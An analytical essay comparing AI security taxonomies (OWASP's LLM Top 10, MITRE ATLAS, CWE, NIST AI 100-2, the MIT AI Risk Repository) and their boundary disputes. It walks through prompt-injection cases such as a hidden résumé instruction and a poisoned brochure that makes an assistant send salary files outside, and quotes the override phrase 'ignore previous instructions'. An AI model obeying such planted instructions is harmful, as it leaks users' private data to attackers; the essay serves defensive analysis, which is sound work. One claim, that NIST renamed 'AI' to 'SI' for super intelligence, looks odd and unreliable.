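People have used these lists for more than raising awareness. For the 2007 web list, van der Stock wrote a preface asking readers not to use it as a standard. They did so anyway, and Pivot Point Security quotes his explanation that because the list is "only theoretically ten things", people think that is all they need to do. Security teams also use the LLM list as a "coverage checklist" when they analyze threats and when they test systems by attacking them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a glossary entry on the 2026 edition.

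Overlap does little harm in a checklist. If three items lead a tester to the same image address, the tester wastes some time but misses nothing. Items that nobody can check are a bigger problem. A tester can open a plugin and see whether it accepts raw SQL, but has no similar way to establish that a company's employees don't trust a model too much. If no private data leaks during a test, that shows only that the prompts used failed to extract any. When a report marks all ten entries as "passed", the amount of evidence behind each mark therefore varies widely.

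Gaps matter more on a checklist than in an introduction, because people may take a completed checklist as proof of safety. OWASP recommends its web Top 10 without reservation only for awareness, and it calls any claim to cover the full list "simply untrue". Saying that a list is meant for awareness therefore excuses its gaps when a team uses it as a reminder, but not when someone uses it to certify a product.

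In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes on a research blog, Star writes that administrators or regulators often try to standardize a boundary object and make its loose and precise sides equivalent. A purchasing department does this when it asks suppliers whether they "comply with the LLM Top 10". The Excessive Agency entry is useful to different teams because each can decide what counts as excessive, but this also means that two suppliers can both answer yes and mean quite different things.

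### Use as a measuring tool

The defense is weakest when people use the list to measure things, as the museum example shows. Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to both boundary objects and standardized methods. Grinnell required collectors to record the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a fixed format, and to preserve specimens in a set way. Collectors could follow these instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory, and biologists could then compare specimens from hundreds of people. A bird without a label was of little use for mapping where species live.

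The disease classification also depends on rules for choosing between categories. A patient who dies with diabetes, pneumonia and heart failure could be counted under any of the three. Statisticians can still produce totals that add up, because they follow coding rules to select one condition on the death certificate as the underlying cause. Howard and Longstaff had a cruder rule for attacks, which was to record the most sophisticated tool involved. Mixed categories can therefore still be used for counting if everyone applies the same rule when a case fits more than one.

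The 2023 list has no rule for choosing between entries when an incident fits more than one. It also has no "other" category, so an analyst must either leave out an incident that fits none of the ten entries or force it into one. Two companies with the same 20 incidents could therefore publish different charts without either making an error. The simplest remedy would be to record the technique, weakness, missing control and impact in separate fields, much as Howard and Longstaff did in 1998. The summarizer leak would then be a single record, which one analyst could count as a prompt injection and another as a disclosure without changing the total number of incidents.

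## The 2025 edition and the argument over category boundaries

OWASP's second edition, dated November 18, 2024 and called the 2025 edition, again ranked ten entries of different kinds (OWASP, 2024). It still did not record technique, weakness, missing control and impact separately. Prompt Injection was the only entry that kept both its name and its rank.

| 2025 edition | Place in 2023 | Change |
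|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | Definition no longer requires an attacker |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | Higher rank |
| 3. Supply Chain | 5 | Higher rank, more on shared and adapted models |
| 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 3, as Training Data Poisoning | Name now includes the model |
| 5. Improper Output Handling | 2, as Insecure Output Handling | Lower rank |
| 6. Excessive Agency | 8 | Expanded for agents |
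| 7. System Prompt Leakage | None | New |
| 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None | New |
| 9. Misinformation | 9, as Overreliance | Named after the output instead of the user's habit |
| 10. Unbounded Consumption | 4, as Model Denial of Service | Adds resource management and part of Model Theft, formerly 10 |
| Absent | 7, Insecure Plugin Design | Removed |

The project's leaders wrote that the list came from brainstorming, voting and feedback from people who secure LLM applications. They explained four of the changes in the document's opening letter, and OWASP (2024) repeated the explanations in a press release the next day. Neither text gives vote totals, so readers again can't tell how close the decisions were.

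### What drove the changes

OWASP wrote the entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* in response to requests for guidance on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which had become a core practice. An application that retrieves documents usually turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It stores the embeddings in a database, converts the user's question in the same way, and adds the closest passages to the prompt. Two of the dangers in the entry arise from this process. If several groups of users share one database, a search by one group may return another group's documents. An attacker who obtains the embeddings can also recover much of the original text from them. OWASP recommends a database that checks permissions.

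OWASP also added System Prompt Leakage in response to requests and what it calls real-world exploits. Many developers had assumed that users could not access the system prompt. In 2023, a stolen prompt was only one scenario under Prompt Injection. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* covers it separately, with examples such as a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a customer's daily transaction limit of $5,000.

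OWASP expanded Excessive Agency because developers were building more agents. Neither the letter nor the press release mentions the removal of Insecure Plugin Design, but the letter warns about unchecked permissions for models that act "as agents or in plug-in settings", so weak access control in plugins now fits under Excessive Agency. Plugins that accept unsafe input fit under Improper Output Handling. Insecure Plugin Design and Excessive Agency were hard to tell apart in 2023, and the removal ended that overlap, whether or not OWASP intended it to.

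Unbounded Consumption grew out of concern about unexpected costs in large deployments. If a company pays its model provider by the amount of text, an attacker can run up an enormous bill without taking the service down. This concern was less new than the press release suggests, since OWASP had already named "high costs" as a result of denial of service in version 1.1. The entry also covers copying a model through many queries, which had been part of Model Theft. Unlimited queries make both attacks possible, but an employee can leak a model's files without querying it.

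Supply Chain rose to third place, much as Gavin Klondike had expected, apparently partly because of new evidence. Wilson said that this risk was largely theoretical in 2023, but that the project had since seen "poisoned foundation models and tainted datasets causing real-world disruptions", as quoted by Tripwire. In one of OWASP's own cases, attackers apparently exploited five flaws in Ray, a framework for managing AI infrastructure, and affected many servers. OWASP also describes PoisonGPT, a model altered to spread misinformation, as "an actual attack", although the security company Mithril had uploaded it to show that this was possible.

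Sensitive Information Disclosure rose further, from sixth place to second. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reports that the entries are ranked by criticality, but OWASP did not explain this rise in its letter or press release.

The press release also introduced the project's first sponsors, eleven security companies. The 2025 edition cites work by at least three of them: HiddenLayer on tampered models, Lasso Security on invented software packages, and Prompt Security on leaked prompts. Such companies have cases to contribute because they look for these flaws, but they also sell protection against them, so requests from "the community" are not a neutral measure of danger.

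### Harang's critique

In January 2025 Rich Harang, who had not worked on this edition, published *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, a lightly edited Bluesky thread. Harang presents it as one person's opinion after a first reading, but readers can check most of the points against OWASP's text.

Harang was glad the list existed and liked several entries. In Harang's view, OWASP had basically got Prompt Injection right, with scenarios like those Harang had seen in practice, though the indirect form is more important than the direct one. Harang called Improper Output Handling "very good" because it tells developers to identify which components use a model's output and to make the output safe for them. Harang also approved of the advice under Excessive Agency but would rename the entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the old rule that a program should have only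 the permissions its task requires. The new name would describe a missing control instead of a design practice, and a missing control is easier for a reviewer to look for.

The main complaint is that titles, threats and recommended measures often don't match. The clearest example is System Prompt Leakage. In Harang's words, "the risk isn't the prompt leaking, it's thinking it won't". OWASP largely agrees, stating in the entry that disclosure of the prompt is not the real risk and that nobody should use the prompt as a security control. In the bank example, the leaked limit matters only if the chatbot is supposed to enforce it, since a customer who reads the limit learns little if the payment software checks every transaction. OWASP lists enforcing security controls outside the model as the fourth measure, whereas Harang would put it first.

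The name has some merit, since a developer who believes the prompt is secret will probably look for a heading about leaks. OWASP's later name for the entry, which Real Python gives as "hidden context exposure", still refers to the exposure rather than the mistaken belief.

In the entry on Sensitive Information Disclosure, OWASP advises developers to conceal the system prompt, but five entries later it says the prompt is not a secret. Harang also objects that the first entry mixes leaks of training data, leaks of what users type, and an older attack on an email filter that involved no generative AI. OWASP recommends homomorphic encryption there, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. This protects a model or its users from an untrustworthy server operator, but not from an attacker who sends the model questions and reads the answers. Harang is less convincing in doubting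 that differential privacy, which adds noise to data or outputs, makes a model robust against attacks. OWASP recommends it here to make individual data points hard to recover, which is its purpose.

The Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning categories overlap. OWASP concedes this in the Supply Chain entry, which it says "focuses on the supply-chain aspect". That rule does little to separate them, because most developers get their models and much of their data from someone else, and one of the Supply Chain scenarios is titled "Dataset Poisoning". Harang would also move LeftoverLocals, an attack that recovers data from a graphics processor's memory, to Sensitive Information Disclosure, since the rest of the Supply Chain entry concerns tampering.

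Harang found a more serious problem: the advice on poisoning omits access control on training data. Cleaning the data achieves little if somebody can contaminate it again. The advice under Supply Chain to patch outdated components makes sense for ordinary software, but Harang knows of no good way to repair a model trained on bad data except to retrain it from scratch and distribute the new version.

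Harang argues that the vector entry could be divided among Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. This is supported by one of the entry's scenarios, in which an applicant submits a résumé with white text on a white background that tells the model to recommend the candidate. OWASP calls this data poisoning, but in 2023 it put a very similar résumé under Prompt Injection, and David C uses one to explain indirect prompt injection. Under the distinction Harang suggests, the résumé is a prompt injection because the applicant is trying to control the output precisely, whereas data poisoning means adding junk so that the system will repeat it.

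Readers had trouble with the same boundary. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes a kind of model poisoning in which an attacker manipulates a deployed model through malicious inputs instead of interfering with its training. This is hard to distinguish from prompt injection.

If the vector entry were divided, recovering text from embeddings would not fit obviously into any of Harang's three categories, although it could go under Sensitive Information Disclosure. The security vendor IronCore Labs called the entry one of the most important new risks and regretted that OWASP had not described the specific harms in detail. Harang also counts the entry among the good ones for readers who think of it as "RAG Security".

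Query rate limits fit the title of Unbounded Consumption. But under the same entry OWASP also recommends watermarking output, which concerns copied models, and filtering "glitch tokens", which Harang would move to Prompt Injection. OWASP also recommends a central inventory of models, which Harang thought had little to do with consumption. The 2023 list had a similar registry under Model Theft, so this advice probably carried over when OWASP merged that entry into Unbounded Consumption.

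### Whether misinformation belongs on a security list

Harang thought the content of the Misinformation entry was fine but did not consider it strictly a security issue. The older version, OWASP's *LLM09*, focused on people or systems trusting a model's errors without checking them. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* focuses on the false output and treats overreliance as a related issue that makes the effects worse. False output is easier to test for, because a developer can ask the application questions with known answers.

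OWASP's best argument for including misinformation is still the example of a malicious package published under a name that a model invented. In the new version, the attackers first experiment with popular coding assistants to learn which nonexistent packages the assistants often suggest. OWASP also points to losses without any attacker. Air Canada's chatbot gave travelers false information, and a customer successfully sued the airline. In another scenario, a company's medical diagnosis chatbot harms patients because it is not accurate enough, and OWASP says that the harm requires no attacker.

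Harang thinks developers and users should know about such errors, but that a list of security risks is the wrong place to tell them. Defining a security risk as something that requires an attacker would exclude these errors, but it would also exclude cases that few people would deny are security problems, such as a customer accidentally seeing another customer's data.

A better test may be whether someone gained access or control they should not have had. The customer who saw the wrong data did, and so did whoever wrote the malicious package. The medical chatbot's bad advice may be far worse, but the patient had every right to use the chatbot. By this test, the package stays on the list, possibly under Supply Chain, while the diagnosis is an ordinary safety problem for people who can judge medical advice.

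The broader view is useful to a small company that has nobody responsible for its chatbot's accuracy, since the OWASP list may be the only document on LLM risks that its managers read. But it also makes it hard to decide what to exclude. The vector entry includes an assistant that becomes less empathetic after a developer adds retrieval. The assistant tells a person overwhelmed by student debt to pay it off quickly and cut unnecessary expenses, advice that OWASP calls correct but lacking in empathy. If that example belongs on a security list, the decision to drop inadequate alignment in 2023 looks arbitrary.

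Listing both kinds of problem together shows that a remedy for one can worsen the other. OWASP's first recommendation against misinformation, the ninth entry, is retrieval-augmented generation, which draws answers from verified documents. But outsiders can hide instructions in any retrieved document they can write or edit. A team that follows the recommendation may therefore have more work to do on prompt injection (the first entry) and on vector and embedding weaknesses (the eighth).

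### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The second boundary dispute concerns prompt injection, the entry at the top of the list. Version 1.1 describes direct prompt injections as "also known as 'jailbreaking'". Sander Schulhoff of Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use language models, had thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, but he reports in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that a conversation on X "completely changed my mind". According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, the conversation began when Riley Goodside presented an attack that used invisible text. A user called Pliny the Prompter asked whether this was really prompt injection, and Simon Willison explained the difference between the two terms.

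A month later, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes the two definitions. Prompt injection is a class of attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking covers attacks that try to get past the safety filters built into the model. Willison does not call an attack prompt injection unless the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

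OWASP stopped treating "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as synonyms in the 2025 edition, but did not adopt Willison's distinction. It calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Schulhoff had abandoned much the same view nine months earlier. The three definitions classify some cases differently.

| Case | Version 1.1 | 2025 edition | Willison |
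|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes a translation app ignore its developer's instructions and print a joke | Direct prompt injection, or jailbreaking | Direct prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| A user talks a bare model, with no application around it, into an answer that its maker trained it to refuse | Unclear, because there is no system prompt to overwrite | Jailbreaking, and therefore prompt injection | Jailbreaking |
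| A hidden sentence on a web page makes an assistant forward the user's mail | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |

The mail theft is the best reason to keep the terms separate. Forwarding a message is an ordinary task that no safety filter needs to refuse, so a model that nobody could jailbreak might still send the bank's letters to a stranger. Different people also have to address the two problems. OWASP itself writes that preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to a model's training and safety mechanisms, which is work for the model's maker. The developer of a mail assistant can't retrain the model but can remove its permission to send mail.

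There is also a case for one broad category that covers both jailbreaking and prompt injection. Attackers can use similar tricks for both, and in one of OWASP's prompt injection scenarios, a seemingly meaningless string of characters bypasses a model's safety measures. A tester may reasonably try such strings in the same session as hidden instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that people often use the two terms as synonyms, but treats them as different techniques. The separation matters more to anyone who counts incidents, because a broad category groups a user who gets a chatbot to swear with an attacker who steals someone's email.

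OWASP also widened the category by dropping version 1.1's requirement that an attacker manipulate the model. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection occurs whenever prompts "alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways", even by accident. OWASP's example is a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written with AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction pastes the advertisement into a model and triggers the detection. OWASP calls this unintentional, but the company planted the instruction on purpose, so Willison's narrower definition would probably cover it too. Read literally, OWASP's new definition also includes a badly worded question that confuses a chatbot.

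### Why the comparison with SQL injection failed

Willison's definition depends on joined text because he modeled the name on SQL injection. The comparison still describes how applications become vulnerable, but it failed as a guide to fixing them because neither Willison nor Wilson's group at OWASP found a defense as reliable as the parameterized query.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also became more pessimistic. Around 2023 it suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous. Many colleagues with web security experience assumed that the two problems were conceptually similar, which can undermine their defenses. They may expect a product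 to stop prompt injection, when they have to design the application assuming that some attacks will succeed.

On this point the 2025 edition is in some ways worse than its predecessor. In version 1.1, OWASP blamed the missing separation between instructions and data. In the 2025 edition, it instead blamed "the stochastic influence at the heart of the way models work", meaning randomness. But a model with no randomness, which always picks the most probable next token, can still follow a hidden instruction, and would then do so every time.

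The recommended measures changed as well. Version 1.1 began with limited privileges and user approval. OWASP now begins with instructions in the system prompt, including one to ignore attempts to change the instructions. Fixed output formats are second, and filters, which the project had removed from this entry in 2023, are third. Privileges and approval are fourth and fifth. OWASP doesn't say that the order is a ranking, but a developer who follows it will start with a measure that an attacker can override with a prompt. The first item is also hard to reconcile with System Prompt Leakage, where OWASP advises developers to avoid controlling a model's behavior through the system prompt where possible.

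David C warns against filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly. He wants designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and then to limit the damage with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgment. He likes a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. OWASP had proposed nearly the same rule for plugins in version 0.5 of its first list.

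Attackers will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so he also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. If the remaining risk is too great, he suggests that an LLM may be the wrong technology for the job.

David C keeps only the historical part of the comparison. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults and methods made the flaw rare after a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. The decline could be harder to repeat this time, because web developers had a complete fix that they only had to adopt.

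## Catalogs built on attacker techniques, code weaknesses and sources of risk

OWASP's ten entries name different kinds of things, and this causes many of the disputes over their boundaries. Other catalogs avoid some of these disputes by covering only one kind, such as attackers' techniques or flaws in code, or by recording several kinds separately. Each leaves something out, so people who need the missing part have to match one catalog to another.

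### Attacker techniques: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS, which grew out of the matrix that Microsoft and MITRE announced in 2020, sorts what attackers do to AI systems into two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal in a step, such as getting data out of an organization, and a technique is a way to achieve it. ATLAS also includes mitigations, as well as case studies that break an attack down into the techniques involved.

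Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three levels of "technique maturity":

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, was a demonstration. Unlike OWASP's 2023 list, the ATLAS website now lets visitors filter its matrix by maturity, which helps a security team with little time decide what to deal with first.

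The labels don't measure how often attackers use a technique or how much harm it causes. One real incident is enough to make a technique "realized", so a method that criminals use every day has the same label as one that somebody used once. A label can also be too low, because attackers may have used the technique without anyone noticing or reporting it.

ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Version 5.5.0 had 16 tactics, 97 techniques and 58 sub-techniques, according to the security company ThreatConnect. The training organization EC-Council counts 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

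Much of this growth came from a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) ran with its members. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They thank 16 organizations, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, several banks and a hospital operator. The number of techniques therefore depends on what attackers invented, what these contributors chose to study, and how finely MITRE divided that material. MITRE has also begun publishing monthly updates.

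Because ATLAS describes attacks step by step, analysts can look for steps that many attacks share. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, CTID (2026) mapped the attackers' behavior to ATLAS, drew the sequence, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A defender who blocks one may stop several attacks at once.

The border between ATLAS and ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalog, has become less clear. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques among the October 2026 changes in ATT&CK version 20. According to a Japanese trade report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), they include prompt injection, which ATLAS also lists, and the theft of data through AI agents.

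### Weaknesses in code: CWE

CWE describes flaws in a product, whether or not anyone attacks it. MITRE has added several entries for generative AI. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish this data from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426 covers products that don't sufficiently validate what a generative model returns. CWE-1434 covers unsafe model settings, such as a "temperature" that makes the output too random for the task.

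CWE-1427's official name begins with "improper neutralization", the phrase MITRE uses for SQL injection and similar flaws. The name suggests that a developer could neutralize the input properly. If David C is right that nobody can fully separate instructions from data in a language model, then nearly every product that puts outside text into a prompt has this weakness to some degree. The entry would then apply equally to a harmless summarizer and an assistant that can empty a bank account. The assistant is dangerous because of its permissions, which other CWE entries cover.

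Many problems on OWASP's list have no AI-specific entry of their own in CWE. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched nine of the 2025 list's ten entries to CWE, but mostly had to use weaknesses written for ordinary software. For Excessive Agency, they chose missing authorization (CWE-862) and missing authentication (CWE-306). These fit an assistant that skips a permission check, but not one permitted to do far more than its job requires.

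The match for OWASP's vector and embedding entry is also loose. One of the two weaknesses matched to it is CWE-208, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes to respond. Recovering the original text from stolen embeddings doesn't require measuring response times.

Singh and colleagues found no direct equivalent in CWE for Misinformation, which they say comes from the way models generate text rather than from a classical flaw in the code. It is reasonable for a dictionary of software weaknesses to leave it out, and Rich Harang would have drawn the line for OWASP's security list in much the same place. But a company that tracks its problems only by CWE number has no number for a chatbot that gives customers false information.

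### Attacks by aim and stage: NIST AI 100-2

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, covers attacks on both older machine learning and generative AI. In the current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, classify each attack along five dimensions:

- the type of system, which is either predictive, like a spam filter, or generative, like a chatbot
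- the stage at which the attack happens, during training or after deployment
- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data or over a web page that the model will read
- the attacker's knowledge of the system

Barreno and colleagues used some of these distinctions in 2006, including the one between availability and integrity violations. NIST adds privacy violations and, for generative AI only, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system.

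NIST lists an attack under each goal it can serve. Indirect prompt injection has one number, NISTAML.015, and appears under availability, integrity and privacy, because a hidden instruction can disable an assistant, distort its answers or make it leak data. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. A count of incidents by these numbers would therefore group all indirect injections together but divide model poisonings by their result. "Supply chain" is also an odd heading beside the four goals, since it describes the attacker's route, as it does on OWASP's list.

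The taxonomy has a sensible answer to the dispute over prompt injection and jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for any attack by a system's main user. These attacks include jailbreaks, which aim to get around restrictions on output, and direct prompt injection, in which the user's text is combined with more trusted instructions from the developer. This keeps Willison's distinction while providing a term that covers both. Unfortunately, the index lists the entire group as "Prompt Injection", so readers who use only the index will find OWASP's broad meaning instead.

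NIST added that index in the 2025 edition, when it restructured the part on generative AI, so that people could refer to attacks precisely. The previous edition, dated 2023, came out in January 2024. It had a category of "abuse", which GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* explains as repurposing a system for the attacker's own objectives through indirect prompt injection. The 2025 index has a category of "misuse" instead, but lists only direct attacks there and places indirect injection under the other three goals. An organization that had filed incidents under "abuse" would have to re-examine each one.

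NIST's scope is narrower than OWASP's. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies. They also exclude failures that need no attacker, such as inaccuracy, so their taxonomy does not cover OWASP's example of a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, or a case where a customer accidentally sees another customer's data.

In November 2026 NIST published a draft successor to its 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, and invited comments until December 18. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. NIST now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where it used "AI" in 2025, so a keyword search could easily miss one of the editions.

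### Causes and domains: the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository covers far more than security. Peter Slattery and colleagues published it in August 2024 after collecting 43 existing frameworks and extracting 777 risks from them. They classified each risk once by cause and once by domain, rather than trying to fit all the risks into one hierarchy.

The classification by cause sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and whether they arise before or after deployment. Each of these three distinctions also has an "other" option, which OWASP's list lacks. For the classification by domain, Slattery and colleagues divided seven broad subjects, including privacy and security, misinformation, and malicious use, into 23 subdomains. When an assistant leaks private data, the risk can fall under privacy and security whether the leak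 was an accident or an attacker deliberately caused it, but the two cases have different causes.

The repository also shows that the older frameworks mentioned, on average, only 34 percent of the 23 subdomains, or about eight of them. The most comprehensive one covered about 70 percent. These figures don't directly show how much any two frameworks overlap, but two that each cover a third of the subdomains may have very little in common. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because a guide to attacks on models has no particular reason to discuss unemployment or the environment.

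The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the security catalogs. It considers ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2 and the OWASP lists valuable but finds that each covers only "slices" of a field that ranges from harmful content to collusion among agents. Cisco proposes its own framework in response, which adds another set of names for readers to match to the others.

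### One poisoned document in four schemes

Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions by searching the company's files. An attacker posing as a supplier sends a brochure containing a hidden instruction to find the salary files and send them to an outside address. Someone saves the brochure in a shared folder. Weeks later, an employee asks about the supplier, and the assistant retrieves the brochure. It then searches for the salary files, which it can read, and uses a tool to send them to the outside address.

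EchoLeak, a vulnerability of this general type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not require the victim to click on anything. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of indirect prompt injection.

| Scheme | What it records about the brochure | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A sequence of techniques: prompt injection, collection of data from the assistant's files, and exfiltration through a tool | The flaw in the product and the size of the loss |
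| CWE | CWE-1427, possibly with CWE-1426 because nothing checked the model's output | The attacker, the order of events, and whether anything leaked |
| NIST AI 100-2 | An attack on the privacy of a deployed generative system, by someone who controls a document it reads | The particular tool, and the reason the assistant could read salary files |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | An intentional human act after deployment, in the domain of privacy and security | The technique and the flaw |

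Each scheme suits a different user. A security analyst can use the ATLAS sequence to decide what to monitor in order to detect the next such brochure. The assistant's developer gets more from CWE, which points to the code that builds the prompt and the code that handles the output. A researcher can use NIST's scheme to compare this attack with others that require control of a document but no access to the model. A government office could use the MIT scheme to count how many of the risks on its list involve deliberate acts.

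None of the four catalogs records how many salaries leaked or what the leak cost, because those facts describe a single incident and the catalogs list only types.

Choosing a category still takes judgment when a catalog sorts only one kind of thing. In ATLAS, the correct technique for collecting the files depends on whether the assistant found them in its retrieval database or through a separate tool. In CWE, missing authorization (CWE-862) also applies if the employee who asked had no right to see salaries, but not if the employee works in payroll. People could disagree about which NIST category fits, because the attacker violated the assistant's integrity by hijacking it, but did so to violate privacy. In the MIT scheme, somebody has to decide whether the cause was the human who wrote the brochure or the AI system that sent the files.

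Still, these disagreements are smaller than the ones OWASP's list allows. Two analysts who use CWE may choose different weaknesses, but with the OWASP list, one might choose an attack and the other a harm.

### Crosswalks between catalogs

A company may need several of these catalogs at once. Its testers might report findings by OWASP entry, its developers might track flaws by CWE number, and its monitoring software might use ATLAS. A crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one catalog to those of another, is supposed to let them exchange results.

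The table by Singh and colleagues maps nine of the ten OWASP entries to CWE, with 19 matches in total. Part of the table shows why the matches are rarely one-to-one.

| OWASP entry, 2025 edition | Matching CWE entries |
|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | CWE-77, CWE-79, CWE-89, CWE-94, CWE-1427 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | CWE-200 |
| System Prompt Leakage | CWE-200 |
| Misinformation | None |

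Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot reveals its system prompt and files this under System Prompt Leakage. The crosswalk maps that entry to CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. Another team converting CWE-200 back would get two possible entries and couldn't tell which one the tester meant. A further conversion to ATLAS or NIST would probably lose more information.

A match can also mean different things. CWE-1427 roughly describes the weakness behind prompt injection. CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a website delivers an attacker's code to a visitor's browser. Singh and colleagues include it to compare language model risks with the most similar risks in web security. In both cases a program acts on untrusted content, but a company that searched its records for CWE-79 to count its prompt injections would mostly find ordinary website bugs. A crosswalk used for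 counting would have to state whether two categories are the same, one contains the other, or they only resemble each other.

Each catalog's categories depend on what it sorts, so better editing can't remove all of the mismatch between catalogs. A technique may exploit several weaknesses, and a weakness may be open to several techniques, so an accurate table mapping one to the other will have more than one match in many rows, whichever it lists first.

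Crosswalks also go out of date, sometimes because both catalogs change. A 2023 crosswalk would have linked ATLAS's LLM Plugin Compromise technique to its obvious match, OWASP's Insecure Plugin Design. OWASP removed its entry in the 2025 edition, and MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025.

Matches to a catalog are easy to update when a category is renamed but harder to update when it is split. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains that ATT&CK version 19, released in April 2026, split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Somebody now has to decide whether each old match concerned hiding from a defense or disabling one. CTID, which maintains mappings between ATT&CK and security products, notes that ATT&CK gets a new major version twice a year while vendors constantly change what they sell. ATLAS now changes monthly. Leung and colleagues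 dated their study June 2026 but cite an ATLAS version from November 2025, and anyone who publishes on paper or in a journal will have the same difficulty keeping up.

OWASP's 2026 LLM list includes a crosswalk to frameworks from NIST and MITRE. Because the crosswalk belongs to a dated edition, readers know which set of OWASP names it uses. The frameworks it maps to can still change, however. NIST published a draft successor to AI 100-2 in 2026, and if NIST adopts it, a crosswalk to the 2025 edition of AI 100-2 will need another review.

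### Insurers and auditors

A vague match does little harm to a reader who wants to learn about AI security, but it matters more when money depends on the category. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, mostly from OWASP and MITRE catalogs, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material and settled disagreements by discussion.

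| Position | Meaning | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material names the threat, or uses wording broad enough to include it | 243 |
| Silent | The product neither clearly covers nor excludes the threat | 127 |
| Excluded | The product expressly excludes the threat | 91 |
| No position | The product is unrelated, or there is too little evidence | 969 |

Of the 461 combinations with any position, 52.7 percent are affirmative. Leung and colleagues call this an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it. They did not have the contracts, which may cover much less than the product pages suggest.

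The percentage also depends on how finely the catalogs divide threats. Prompt injection and indirect prompt injection are separate items among the 55, although Leung and colleagues say the two almost always occur together for insurance purposes. Each extra threat name adds 26 combinations to the table. Ten of the 55 threats come from an OWASP project on agent "skills" that was still in its trial stage. Leung and colleagues kept the overlapping threats so that readers could trace them to the original catalogs, which they say insurers consult. That is a good reason, but it means the 52.7 percent reflects the number of labels more than the number of distinct dangers.

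The stolen salary files show how much the label can matter. Classified by its harm, the case is sensitive information disclosure, which eight products publicly claim to cover. It is also an example of what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. No product in the study explicitly covers or excludes that combination.

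An older cyber policy may pay for "unauthorized access" to a computer system, but the brochure's sender never logged in, and the assistant had permission to read the files. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the wording of such policies as open to dispute in cases of prompt injection. A poisoned document might instead lead to a claim under technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers faulty technology services. An insurer has to decide which policy pays, so it can't accept several descriptions of an incident as equally true, as a reader of OWASP's list can.

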